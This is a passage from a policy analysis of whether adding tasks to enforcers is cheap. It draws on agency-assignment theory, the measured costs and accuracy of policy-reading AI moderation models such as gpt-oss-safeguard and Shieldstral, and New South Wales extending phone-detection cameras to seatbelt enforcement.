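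The model explains why a legislature passes a law but not why it picks one agency over another. To reach step 1, we also have to assume that an agency's capacity carries over to tasks it has never done. The historical evidence is only suggestive. Congress made an average of 240 changes to the US Code per two-year term in the decade before the civil service reform of 1883, and about 340 in the decade after. The reform began to replace political patronage with professional staff, and the average passed 1,300 as the share of federal workers under the new rules climbed from 20 percent in the 1890s to 80 percent in 1920. Huber and McCarty warn that this is not hard evidence of causation, and a growing industrial economy would presumably have needed more legislation anyway.

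The 2004 article adds that politicians with weak bureaucracies have little incentive to reform them. Capable bodies might therefore keep attracting tasks while weak ones stay weak.

### One agency or two?

Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, asks whether a legislature would ever combine tasks if doing so saved nothing. He assumes that the costs of two tasks simply add up, whoever performs them, so there are no economies of scope. Any reason to combine them must then come from the way the legislature controls its agencies. Events in the model run in this order:

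1. The legislature gives both tasks to one agency, or gives each task to a separate agency.
2. It sets each agency's budget and promises rewards that depend on results.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on its work, which the legislature cannot see, and keeps whatever it does not spend.
4. Each task succeeds or fails, and the legislature pays the rewards.

The legislature sets an agency's budget beforehand, and that budget limits what the agency can do. The rewards come afterwards and need not be cash. They could be lighter oversight, more autonomy, a friendly appointee or a better budget next time.

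An agency chooses the probability $p$ that a task will succeed, at a cost of $mp^2$, where $m$ measures how expensive the task is. The legislature values a success at 1, so it prefers $p = 1/(2m)$. An agency that values a success at $d$ prefers $p = d/(2m)$, which is higher than what the legislature prefers if $d$ is above 1 and lower if $d$ is below 1.

For example, if $m$ is 1 for both tasks, the legislature wants each to succeed with probability 0.5, which costs 0.25 per task. Officials value success at 1.5 on task 1 and only 0.5 on task 2. With separate agencies, the legislature gives the first agency a budget of exactly 0.25. That agency would like to do more, but it can only spend its whole budget and reach 0.5. The other agency spends 0.0625 and reaches 0.25. The legislature's gain is the sum of the probabilities minus the spending, which is 0.75 − 0.3125 = 0.4375.

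With one agency and no rewards, the legislature does best by providing a budget of 0.4. The agency puts 0.36 into task 1 and 0.04 into task 2, reaching probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The legislature's gain falls to 0.4 because the agency diverts money to the task it prefers. Rewards can correct some of this, but Ting proves that separate agencies serve the legislature at least as well whenever officials want at least as much as the legislature on any one task.

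The result reverses when officials want less than the legislature on both tasks. A larger budget then does little to get more work done, because the agency need not spend the extra money on work. Suppose officials do not care about either task, so $d$ is zero. With separate agencies, the best reward is one third for each success. Each agency then succeeds with probability one sixth, and the legislature gains about 0.17 in total. If one agency has both tasks, the legislature can instead offer 0.2 for a single success and 1.4 for two. Success at one task now makes success at the other more valuable, so the agency works harder at both. It succeeds at each task with probability 0.2, and the legislature's gain is also 0.2. In Ting's set-up the legislature cannot offer such a linked reward to separate agencies, because each is paid only for its own result. If the legislature cannot promise rewards,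 it never gains by combining tasks.

Ting predicts that Congress will add tasks to existing agencies when those agencies want less of the work than Congress does, and create new agencies when existing ones would want more. Extra tasks would then tend to go to reluctant agencies, almost the opposite of what we would expect if agencies grew by lobbying. He has not tested this statistically, but he gives examples, including close air support, which means attacking enemy forces near friendly ground troops. The US Air Force has traditionally preferred targets farther behind the front. If it controlled all military aircraft, it would probably divert resources to those targets, so Congress has a reason to let the Army and the Marine Corps keep their own aircraft, despite the apparent waste.

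Ting's model assumes that the law requires both tasks, so he can explain where a legislature puts them but not how many it creates. But he shows that a body can gain tasks even when adding them saves no money. A long list of tasks is therefore weak evidence that economies of scope produced it.

### What an added task costs the agency

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, tried to explain why agencies often turn down work that would bring them larger budgets. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), resisted years of efforts by members of Congress to persuade him to take on drug trafficking. The Air Force neglected airlift, which means flying other services' troops and equipment where they are needed, and the Navy neglected sealift. As Ting notes, all of these tasks were technically close to work the agencies already did.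 Wilson thought agencies feared losing their sense of mission, paying extra costs and having more ways to fail.

Staff have a sense of mission when they share and support a view of their main job. Managers can then state a general aim, trust staff to work out the details, and offer fewer rewards, since staff want to do the work. An unrelated task weakens this arrangement. Wilson also thought that staff cannot easily balance competing tasks, so they need more instructions and supervision. An estimate of the new task's equipment and salary costs would include little of this.

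Extra tasks can also weaken effort. Glazer and Proost summarise work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, who assume that officials work hard partly to show their talent. When an official has several tasks, the results usually reveal less about that talent, so the official has less reason to work hard. The problem is worst when the agency's mission is vague, and it can lead an able official to refuse some tasks. Glazer and Proost find instead that extra tasks reveal more, because they assume that the principal can judge one project clearly.

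Ting finds Wilson's reasons incomplete. If a new task costs more, the legislature could pay for it. An agency should worry about failure only if somebody will punish it for failing. A sense of mission seems to him no easier to define in advance than technical similarity. He suspects the real loss may be "slack", the spare money an agency can spend as it likes.

The point about money assumes that legislatures fund the duties they assign. In their 2014 article *Why Who Does What Matters*, Hyman and Kovacic write that budgets almost never keep pace with new responsibilities. Both worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and Kovacic was its chairman. They list seven criteria for deciding which agency should get a duty: policy coherence, the agency's reputation or "brand", capacity, adaptability, cohesion, effects on other regulators,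 and politics. They warn that giving an agency one more function than it has the staff, powers and knowledge to handle invites failure. The agency then has to choose what to neglect, its staff favour the work that suits their ambitions, and outsiders often cannot see the choice.

They use the idea of a brand to explain some refusals. The Department of Agriculture tried twice in the 1970s to get rid of the food stamp programme, which helps poor households buy food, because it saw itself as in the food business, not welfare. Enough money can overcome this reluctance. In the 1990s the Australian government asked its competition regulator to monitor the introduction of a new value-added tax, in which the regulator had no particular expertise. The regulator accepted in return for a large budget increase, which it kept when the task ended.

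Some tasks conflict with the ones an agency already has. Hyman and Kovacic give the example of the Minerals Management Service, which collected the government's revenue from oil and gas drilling on federal land and also approved drilling permits. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the government split it into three bodies. The two duties required much of the same knowledge about the same companies, so combining them probably looked economical beforehand.

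Success at one task also doesn't guarantee success at a similar one. The US Social Security Administration ran retirement insurance and later took on disability insurance, which looked like a natural extension. Ting cites the political scientist Martha Derthick's study of how badly the agency coped. Retirement benefits depend mostly on age and earnings history, while a disability claim depends on a judgment about whether somebody can still work. This is a problem for any argument that a good record predicts good performance elsewhere. Ting observes that such difficulties often become clear only in retrospect.

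Ting's counterexample is the US Forest Service. Citing Herbert Kaufman's 1960 study of forest rangers, he says it performed many dissimilar tasks with great success. Lee's account of later decades is less flattering. The Service had built its identity around a sustained supply of timber since its founding in 1905, and Congress later added wildlife, recreation and grazing to its goals. When biologists warned in the 1970s that logging in old forests threatened the spotted owl, the Service was slow to collect information about the bird. Surveys in the early 1980s found that its employees generally favoured timber production over environmental protection. Most likely, the Service could handle many different tasks as long as they did not interfere with timber production.

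### Refusing a task after accepting it

An agency can refuse a duty quietly by accepting it in law and then neglecting it, because US courts generally presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Lee connects this to what he calls the core mission model, which holds that each agency should have a narrow mission and concentrate on it, and that Congress should avoid assigning it other work. He accepts that such an agency can more easily motivate its staff, build expertise and balance its goals. But the agency may keep favouring its original work when something else has become more urgent.

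Lee's most serious example is mortgage lending. Before the financial crisis of 2007, the Federal Reserve and other banking regulators had the power to regulate consumer credit. Giving them this task had looked efficient because they already understood the banks, but they saw their main job as keeping banks sound. Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, whose analysis Lee follows, argue that these regulators had little motivation to protect borrowers. The government's inquiry later criticised the Federal Reserve's failure to stop the flow of toxic mortgages.

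Handing each goal to a separate agency would not remove the conflict, because the agencies would then have to settle it with each other. When Exxon wanted to drill for oil offshore, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted stricter air pollution permits than the Interior Department did, and the dispute ended up in court. Lee therefore proposes that Congress compare three costs. Extending an existing body makes sense when

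$$K_{\text{inside}} < K_{\text{between}} + K_{\text{duplication}}$$

where $K_{\text{inside}}$ is the extra cost of coordinating the task within that body, $K_{\text{between}}$ is the cost of coordinating with another agency that did it instead, and $K_{\text{duplication}}$ is the cost of paying for the same capabilities twice. He doubts that anybody could put accurate dollar figures on these. The inequality is still useful here, because the usual claim that an added task is cheap covers only duplication. For a human agency, the cost inside may be the largest of the three, and it could rise with each unrelated task.

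Congress can also try to combine some benefits of both arrangements. In 2010 it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is officially part of the Federal Reserve but runs independently, so that officials concerned mainly with the soundness of banks don't decide how much attention borrowers get.

It is unclear how much agencies' reluctance protects against mission creep. Wilson's cases are striking, but nobody in this literature has counted how often agencies refuse tasks, and refusals probably attract more attention than quiet acceptance. The SEC objected to enforcing the foreign bribery law in 1977 but was given the job anyway. Neglect limits the practical effect of adding tasks, as when overstretched UN missions leave many of theirs undone. But it is a poor safeguard because officials choose which tasks to neglect, and the Federal Reserve neglected an important one.

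Hyman and Kovacic argue that when a department's duties lose coherence, Congress finds it easier to add more that belong nowhere else. The Interior Department began in 1849 with public lands, patents, Indian affairs and military pensions, and later acquired the census and the District of Columbia's jail and water systems. Similarly, they write that a regulator with broad powers becomes the "default option" for every difficult economic problem, whether or not it has the means to solve it, and that this has periodically happened to the FTC. They draw these patterns from examples, not measurements, and departments can also lose duties, as Interior eventually lost the census to the Commerce Department.

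## What does it cost to give an AI enforcer another rule?

A human agency may need to spend little on buildings and equipment for a new task, but the task can still divide staff attention, require much more supervision and draw staff away from other duties. Step 3 of the argument from low cost is that an added task costs a general-purpose AI enforcer almost nothing. The best evidence on this comes from content moderation, the work of finding posts and messages that break a platform's rules, because companies already use AI for it and researchers have measured some of the costs. An AI enforcer would have a harder job, because moderators judge material the platform already holds and often only have to hide or label a post.

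### The stages of adding a rule

Whoever adds a rule has to pay for seven stages, and a general-purpose model changes the cost of some much more than others.

| Stage | What it involves | Effect of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Defining the breach, the exceptions and the borderline cases | Small: people still have to decide what the rule means |
| Getting the data | Gaining access to whatever would reveal a breach | Almost none |
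| Adapting the model | Making it apply the new rule | Very large: a page of text can replace thousands of examples |
| Running the model | Judging every case | Cheaper than staff, dearer than a simple classifier |
| Testing | Comparing verdicts with cases that people have judged | Small |
| Acting | Blocking, seizing, fining or referring the case | Small |
| Appeals | Hearing people who dispute the result | Small |

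Let $F$ be the total cost of the stages that the principal pays for once: writing, data access, adaptation and testing. If the enforcer judges $n$ cases at a running cost of $r$ each, flags a share $f$ of them, and spends $a$ on each flagged case, including any appeal, the rule costs

$$K = F + n\,(r + fa)$$

A rule can therefore be expensive overall even if adaptation costs nothing and $r$ is tiny.

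### A trained classifier for every rule

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as allowed and forbidden. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the older way to build one. Staff write a policy, collect thousands of examples, and label each as safe or unsafe under that policy. Training then adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels. The classifier is never given the policy, so it has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

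Such a classifier can be accurate, fast and cheap to run. But collecting the examples takes time and money, and any change to the policy means retraining it. Each new rule therefore has its own fixed cost, which is highest for new or very rare offences because examples of them are scarce.

Some developers train one classifier on a fixed list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard, which screens conversations with chatbots, is an example. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested whether it could take on a different list if they simply gave it the text. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled them by hand, and measured each system with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really are breaches) with recall $R$ (the share of real breaches that the system flags):

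$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, where a perfect system would score 1, Llama Guard scored 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Training on one list seems to have made the model worse at following another, so an enforcer built this way would be hard to extend to new rules.

### A model that reads the rule

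OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Anybody can download it and run it on their own computers. It applies a written policy, meaning a rule in ordinary language that the model reads when it judges a case. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains the procedure:

1. A developer writes the policy in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and four to six short examples close to the boundary.
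2. The developer's software sends the model the policy as a system message, the part of the input that holds standing instructions, and the item to judge as a user message.
3. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies. The developer can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.
4. The model returns a verdict in whatever form the policy asks for. It may be a bare 0 or 1, or the number of the broken rule with a short justification.

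To add or change a rule, the developer edits the policy text and runs the model again. The policy needs only a handful of examples, while a trained classifier needs thousands. OpenAI trained the model by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on many labelling tasks, a method it had first used on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. Because the model learned how to apply a policy, the skill carries over, at least partly, to policies it has never seen.

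OpenAI suggests that a video game forum might use the model to find posts about cheating, or a shopping site might use it to find fake reviews. OpenAI uses the model's internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, to help check answers about biology and self-harm. The same kind of system can therefore enforce both very serious and quite trivial rules, which a general-purpose enforcer would need to do to grow as the argument predicts.

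Writing a good policy still takes work. OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly a page) work best, although the model can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI advises writers to avoid words like "generally", to state which rule wins when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. It also says that defining policies that capture the risks teenagers face is one of the biggest challenges for developers. In March 2026 it released ready-made policies for these risks, which OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents as a way to turn safety requirements into usable classifiers.

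Careless drafting also causes problems later. Majumdar and colleagues first gave models one-sentence descriptions of Bluesky's labels, then added the detailed scope and exceptions. These details roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25 percent. A principal who adds a rule in a single sentence would save drafting time but wrongly accuse more people.

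### How well the model judges, and two limits

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores on two public sets of labelled text. One is a moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022, and the other, ToxicChat, consists of questions that users asked a chatbot.

| Model | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
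| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, a larger general-purpose model | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the general-purpose model behind the larger version | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The special training added only about 2.5 points to the larger model's score on each set, so most of the ability to apply a written rule came with the general-purpose model, which supports step 3. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the sets cover familiar harms such as hate and harassment. They provide little evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar rule, such as one on forbidden AI research. The scores are also for one policy at a time. When OpenAI supplied several at once, the larger model got every verdict right for only 46.3 percent of inputs, so a longer list creates a separate accuracy problem.

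OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that developers may prefer one for more complex risks. This weakens step 3 most for the gravest rules. A government trying to stop engineered viruses would be unlikely to rely on a model reading a one-page policy if a dedicated classifier caught more of them, so it would have to pay for labelled examples again.

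The model also takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on everything a platform carries. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to find messages that touch on subjects such as biology, and runs Safety Reasoner only on those. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16 percent of total computing power in some recent launches.

These filters presumably make a new rule much cheaper to add if it is closely related to an existing one. A rule about another dangerous pathogen could rely on the existing biology filter, but a rule about tax fraud would need its own filter, with its own training examples, unless the expensive model read everything.

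### Successors and independent tests

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller policy-reading model from the French company Mistral, with 3 billion parameters. The operator writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. The model calculates the probability that the answer is yes and flags the text if this is above one half. Shieldstral is much cheaper to run than gpt-oss-safeguard because it produces a single token, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

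Mistral tested Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on 52 narrow categories whose names and boundaries differed from those in Shieldstral's training. Shieldstral scored 91.3 percent and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1 percent. On ordinary text benchmarks, both averaged 84.9 percent.

Mistral also measured how much of this ability came from training. On a similar set of unfamiliar categories, the underlying model never flagged anything before safety training. It scored 61.1 percent after training on public data, and 84.4 percent after Mistral added millions of generated examples, many of them near misses. The full training set had about 54.1 million examples. Mistral had to assemble this set only once, and an operator can now add a rule by writing a sentence. Training the model still takes labelled examples, but adding more rules doesn't require more of them.

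Other researchers are extending the approach from texts to actions. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that judges records of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, against a policy the user defines. Some of its training examples change only a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, while others change only a fact, such as whether the agent had authorisation. An enforcer that policed unsafe AI projects would need to distinguish cases that differ in either way.

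Shieldstral did worse in Majumdar and colleagues' independent tests than in Mistral's own. With Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34 percent of the random posts, while human labellers found 2.7 percent in breach, and its F1 score was 0.13. Mistral's benchmarks probably contain a much larger share of harmful items, which makes false positives (items wrongly flagged as breaches) look less serious. Shieldstral may also handle a 3,000-word policy badly because its training questions were short. Either way, an operator could not tell from Mistral's scores how the model would apply a new rule to real traffic.

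General-purpose models did better, with Google's Gemini 3.5 scoring 0.60 on the same posts and the open model Gemma 4 scoring 0.52. Bluesky's own system, which combines automated labels with human moderators, scored 0.22 because it missed most of the harmful posts, although it wrongly flagged none.

The same study also tested giving the models ten past decisions for each label instead of rules. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost as high as with rules, but it cost 2.7 times as much because it had to read all the examples with every post. Written policies are therefore the cheaper way to extend a system, and often the only way, because a new rule has no past decisions to use as examples.

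### The bill for a million items

Suppose a new rule is a 500-token policy that a model reads every time it judges an item. Over one million items, the policy adds 500 million input tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, the rule costs $50.

The assumed price is realistic for a small model. Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which tracks providers' posted prices. But prices ranged from $0.01 for the cheapest models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro, and the median in early 2026 was just under $0.50. At the median, reading the policy costs nearly $250.

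The model also has to read the item and write its reasoning, so the full cost is

$$n\,(t_{\text{policy}} + t_{\text{item}})\,p_{\text{in}} + n\,t_{\text{reasoning}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where each $t$ is a number of tokens, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of a token read and a token written. Assume that an item has 250 tokens, that the model writes 250 tokens of reasoning, and that written tokens cost four times as much as those it reads. At $0.10 for input, reading the policies and items costs $75 and the reasoning costs $100. The total is $175, of which the rule's text accounts for less than a third.

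The marginal cost therefore depends on how the operator adds the rule. A separate pass over every item costs the full $175. Adding the rule to an existing prompt costs only about $50, plus any extra reasoning, but OpenAI has found that each additional policy in a prompt makes the model slightly less accurate.

Measured costs range from a few dollars to nearly $16,000 per million items. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that screen user prompts and AI models' answers. In its tests, gpt-oss-120b, which the larger gpt-oss-safeguard is based on, cost $0.064 per 1,000 user prompts. It caught 93.5 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of the harmless ones, but the test left out borderline cases, which are the hardest.

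| Work | Cost per million items |
|---|---|
| Reading a 500-token policy at $0.10 per million tokens | $50 |
| The same, plus the item and 250 tokens of reasoning | $175 |
| The same at the median price of early 2026 | just under $875 |
| gpt-oss-120b on user prompts, from Waibl and colleagues | $64 |
| GPT-5.2 on AI models' answers, from Waibl and colleagues | $950 |
| Gemini 3.5 on Bluesky posts with the full policy, from Majumdar and colleagues | $12,250 |
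| GPT-5.6 on the same posts and policy, from Majumdar and colleagues | $15,750 |

The Bluesky figures are so high because the models were among the most advanced available, many posts had images, and the policy was about 3,000 words long. The figures are scaled up from bills of $49 and $63 for 4,000 posts. Gemini's bill was $49 with the full policy but only $26 with brief label descriptions. The longer text, which had 166 more rules by the study's count, therefore added about $5,750 per million posts, or about $35 for each rule. These rules were short, averaging 17 words. Even with an advanced model, the running cost of one more rule was small compared with the cost of judging posts at all.

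The cost also depends on how the operator runs the model. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, a specialised classifier with 8 billion parameters, cost $129 per million prompts when it processed them one at a time and about $4 in batches. An enforcer that had to stop something within a second might not be able to wait for a batch to fill.

Neither study measured the cost of human reviewers, but the cheaper models cost so much less that the exact wage hardly matters. If a person needed 30 seconds per item, a million items would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, and cost about $167,000 at an assumed $20 per hour. Reviewers would have to accept less than one cent an hour to match gpt-oss-120b's $64, and about $1.90 an hour to match GPT-5.6 on the Bluesky posts, which is not far from real wages in some poor countries. Step 3 is therefore much safer for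 text and small models than for images and the most advanced models.

A tiny cost per post can still add up at high volume. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from ten months of Bluesky, a small network compared with Facebook or TikTok. Adding a 500-token rule to a cheap model's prompt would cost about $57,000 over that many posts. Judging them all with GPT-5.6 and the full policy would cost about $18 million. A system like Bostrom's Panopticon, which would watch continuous video of whole populations, would have far more material to judge, and none of these tests covered video.

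### How fast the price is falling

The posted price of a million input tokens fell from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 600-fold drop in less than five years, and the newer model was much more capable. How fast prices have fallen for a fixed level of capability is less clear. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) links 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale based on benchmark scores. It estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 59 percent.

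Almost all of this decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Prices of models already on sale dropped by about 7 percent a year. Because the decline depended on new models, it came in steps: half of it occurred in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Other estimates show prices falling much faster. Zhu cites one by Gundlach and colleagues that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Such studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a set level, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. The cheapest adequate model is the better guide for an enforcer whose rule needs a fixed amount of skill, such as recognising a known forbidden recipe. But if offenders use ever better AI to hide what they are doing, the enforcer needs more skill each year and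 would have to keep buying newer models. The average posted price of the benchmarked models on sale rose slightly over Zhu's period.

The price of a completed task can also fall more slowly than the price of a token, because a newer model may write more reasoning before it answers. If the price per token halves and the model writes twice as much, the bill stays the same. Zhu found no reliable fall in the price per completed task, but the evidence is weak because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data covered only 14 of the 87 models in their study. Zhu says the new data cannot test their result, so it is still unclear whether the price per task falls more slowly than the price per token.

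Further price drops would change little for an enforcer that reads short texts, since its running cost per rule is already tiny compared with its other costs. They would matter more for enforcers that check images or long records of what AI agents do. If prices fell tenfold, checking a million Bluesky posts with Gemini would cost about $1,200, and a principal who had ruled out checking every post might reconsider.

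### The stages that stay expensive

A model that can apply any rule still needs evidence of the breach. The models in the Bluesky study saw each post by itself, but a reply may be rude only in the context of its conversation, and a post may link to harmful material on another page. An enforcer that screened orders for synthetic DNA could read a policy on tax fraud immediately, but it could not apply the policy without access to tax records, which might require a new law.

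Any ministry can download gpt-oss-safeguard and write its own policy, so economies of scope would come mostly from the stages of enforcement that AI has not made cheap. An existing enforcer has an advantage when it already holds the relevant records or has the power to act on them.

Testing a new rule requires cases with known answers. Two of the Bluesky researchers labelled each of the 4,000 posts independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Among the 1,000 random posts, only 27 were harmful, so a tester who wanted 100 harmful posts would have to label about 3,700 random ones. If one item in 100,000 broke the rule, the tester would have to label ten million to find 100 violations. The catastrophic acts that a narrow enforcer exists to stop are much rarer than that.

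Testers can write artificial cases instead, but these can mislead. When Waibl and colleagues first ran their test, a small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97 percent. Another Mistral model had written the artificial examples, and the researchers think the small model recognised its style. After they paraphrased those examples, the small model's score fell to 94 percent, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

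Testers could reuse some of their work across rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, labels each image by applying explicit rules to attributes that labellers have voted on. When a policy changes, a tester could in principle apply the new rule to the old attributes without having anyone look at the images again. This would work only for rules that depend on attributes already recorded, which again favours new rules similar to the existing ones.

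People also have to decide what the rule means. Majumdar and colleagues studied posts on which Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed after reading the same policy. When two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Somebody with the authority to interpret the rule would have to settle such cases, because more computing power would not.

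The remaining costs depend on how many cases the enforcer flags. Judging by its scores, Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 of the 1,000 random posts, and about 15 of those were harmless. At that rate it would flag 33,000 posts in a million. If acting on a flagged post, including any appeal, cost only $1 on average, the total would be $33,000, well above the $12,250 bill for the model. Acting against a laboratory or a data centre would cost far more than $1 per case, although a good enforcer would presumably flag far fewer of them.

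Automation could make appeals cheaper if reviewers could see from the model's written reasons which rule it had applied and why. OpenAI's policy format can require the model to give these reasons, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented material, including policy language that does not reflect the developer's policy. A reviewer would have to check the reasons against the actual rule before relying on them.

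## What happened when automated enforcers already in use were given more to do?

Road cameras, number-plate readers and image scanners can test the claim that an added task is cheap, because governments and police forces have already given some of them extra work or asked to. The cases can show how tasks are added but not how often, because they exclude systems that kept only their original task. These systems are also narrow, and people run them. Software that recognises a phone in a driver's hand cannot read a policy on tax fraud, and officials decide what it looks for. The cases therefore show how equipment bought for one task makes the next one cheap, but not how a general AI enforcer would behave.

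### Seatbelts and phone cameras in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales installed cameras in 2019 to catch drivers using mobile phones and began enforcement in March 2020. The cameras photograph passing vehicles with an infrared flash. AI software picks out images that seem to show an offence, and an authorised person reviews them.

The proposal for a second task seems to have started with officials. The state's Centre for Road Safety paid researchers at Monash University to estimate the benefit of using the same cameras against speeding and against people who don't wear seatbelts. The seatbelt estimate, by Stephan and Allen (2021), in *Modelling the Trauma Reductions of Applying Mobile Phone Detection Cameras*, rests on a standard formula from epidemiology for the share of injuries that would be avoided or made less severe if everybody wore a belt:

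$$\text{share} = \frac{P\,(R-1)}{P\,(R-1)+1}$$

Here $P$ is the proportion of injured people who were not wearing a belt and $R$ is how many times likelier an unbelted person is to be hurt in a crash. Among front-seat occupants who died, $P$ was 15.54 percent, and the more cautious of Stephan and Allen's two values for $R$ was 1.82, so the formula gives about 11 percent. The Centre expected cameras to persuade 20 to 30 percent of offenders to buckle up. On that basis, Stephan and Allen estimated that the added task would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years. They valued this at A$139 million to A$210 million.

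The state did not act on the estimate for more than two years. In October 2023 a new Labor government announced the change in the NSW Government's *Cameras to enforce seatbelt compliance for road safety’s sake* (2023), which quoted the modelled savings in lives. The roads minister, John Graham, called the plan "straightforward and cost-effective". The previous government had introduced the phone cameras, so a different party gave the network its second task. The delay resembles the slow spread of Social Security numbers. Other agencies could have used the numbers cheaply, but most did not do so for nearly two decades.

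The cameras needed new legal authority before they could enforce seatbelt laws. NSW Parliament's *Road Transport Legislation Amendment (Automated Seatbelt Enforcement) Bill 2023* (2023) provided it through eleven amendments to one act and a few consequential changes to another. The bill widened the legal definition of a camera-recorded offence to include seatbelt offences and made a photograph prima facie evidence, which a court accepts as proof unless the driver rebuts it. It also allowed photographs from other approved cameras, such as speed and red-light cameras, and not only from the phone cameras that the ministers had talked about.

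Jenny Aitchison, the minister who introduced the bill, said it would "enable us to better utilise transport enforcement cameras already being used across the state" (NSW Parliament's *Legislation Review Digest*, 2023). This reason is very close to step 2 of the argument from low cost. She also said the bill built on the existing legal framework for road safety cameras. An enforcer's first task can therefore also make the legal work for its second cheaper, because the drafters have a model to copy.

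The clearest documented objection came from the parliamentary committee that wrote the digest and checks bills for their effect on personal rights. When a driver stopped by police for a seatbelt offence goes to court, the prosecution has to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The committee said the bill reversed this burden by relying on accurate technology to help determine guilt. It noted that some people are lawfully exempt, for instance on medical grounds. It accepted that such a reversal is sometimes justified and that the offence carried no prison sentence, and it referred the matter to Parliament without recommending rejection.

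The committee published its digest on 21 November 2023, and the upper house passed the bill two days later without changing the burden of proof. The House in Review's *In the House Thursday 23 November 2023* (2023) records only one successful amendment, which made the bill harsher. The government had planned nine months of warning letters before any fines. The Greens moved to remove the warning period, the Opposition supported them, and the amendment passed by 15 votes to 13. The text that NSW Parliament adopted requires the transport department to deal with each detected offence under the law and forbids it to send a warning instead, so the department lost an option that its own ministers wanted it to have.

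Other enforcement technologies in the state had started with warning letters, according to NSW Government's *Cameras to enforce seatbelt law from July 1* (2024), so drivers had less protection when seatbelt enforcement was added. One reason may be that seatbelts had been compulsory since 1971, so few people could claim not to know the rule. *Seat Belt Enforcement Technology is Welcomed*, from the Australasian College of Road Safety, the region's main professional body for road safety, also called for existing infrastructure to be used immediately.

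### What the cameras found

The cameras began enforcing seatbelt law on 1 July 2024. In the first 21 days they checked 8.3 million vehicles, and the state issued more than 11,400 penalties, according to NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences*. That was more than police issued for the same offence in all of 2023. About one in 700 vehicles checked led to a fine of A$410 and three demerit points, and the offence rate was about two and a half times what the government had expected.

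About three-quarters of the penalties were for wearing a belt incorrectly, for example with the sash under the arm. The NSW Government's *Buckle up* (2025) reports that the proportion rose to 88 percent over the first year, and that nearly two-thirds of those fines went to drivers whose passengers were at fault. The cameras can't identify passengers or tell how old they are, so the state fines only the driver, whereas a police officer at the roadside can also fine a passenger aged 16 or over. The cameras' limits therefore changed who was fined, although the seatbelt rule stayed the same.

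A press article, *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines*, cites state revenue office data showing more than 126,000 camera fines for seatbelt offences in the year to June 2025, worth over A$50 million. These figures are consistent with each other, since 126,000 fines at A$410 each would come to about A$52 million. They also fit the 75,000 passenger offences that Aitchison gave, since there would be about 74,000 if 88 percent of the fines were for incorrect use and two-thirds of those concerned passengers. Police had been fining a little over 10,000 people a year for seatbelt offences, so the cameras issued about twelve times as many fines under a fifty-year-old law.

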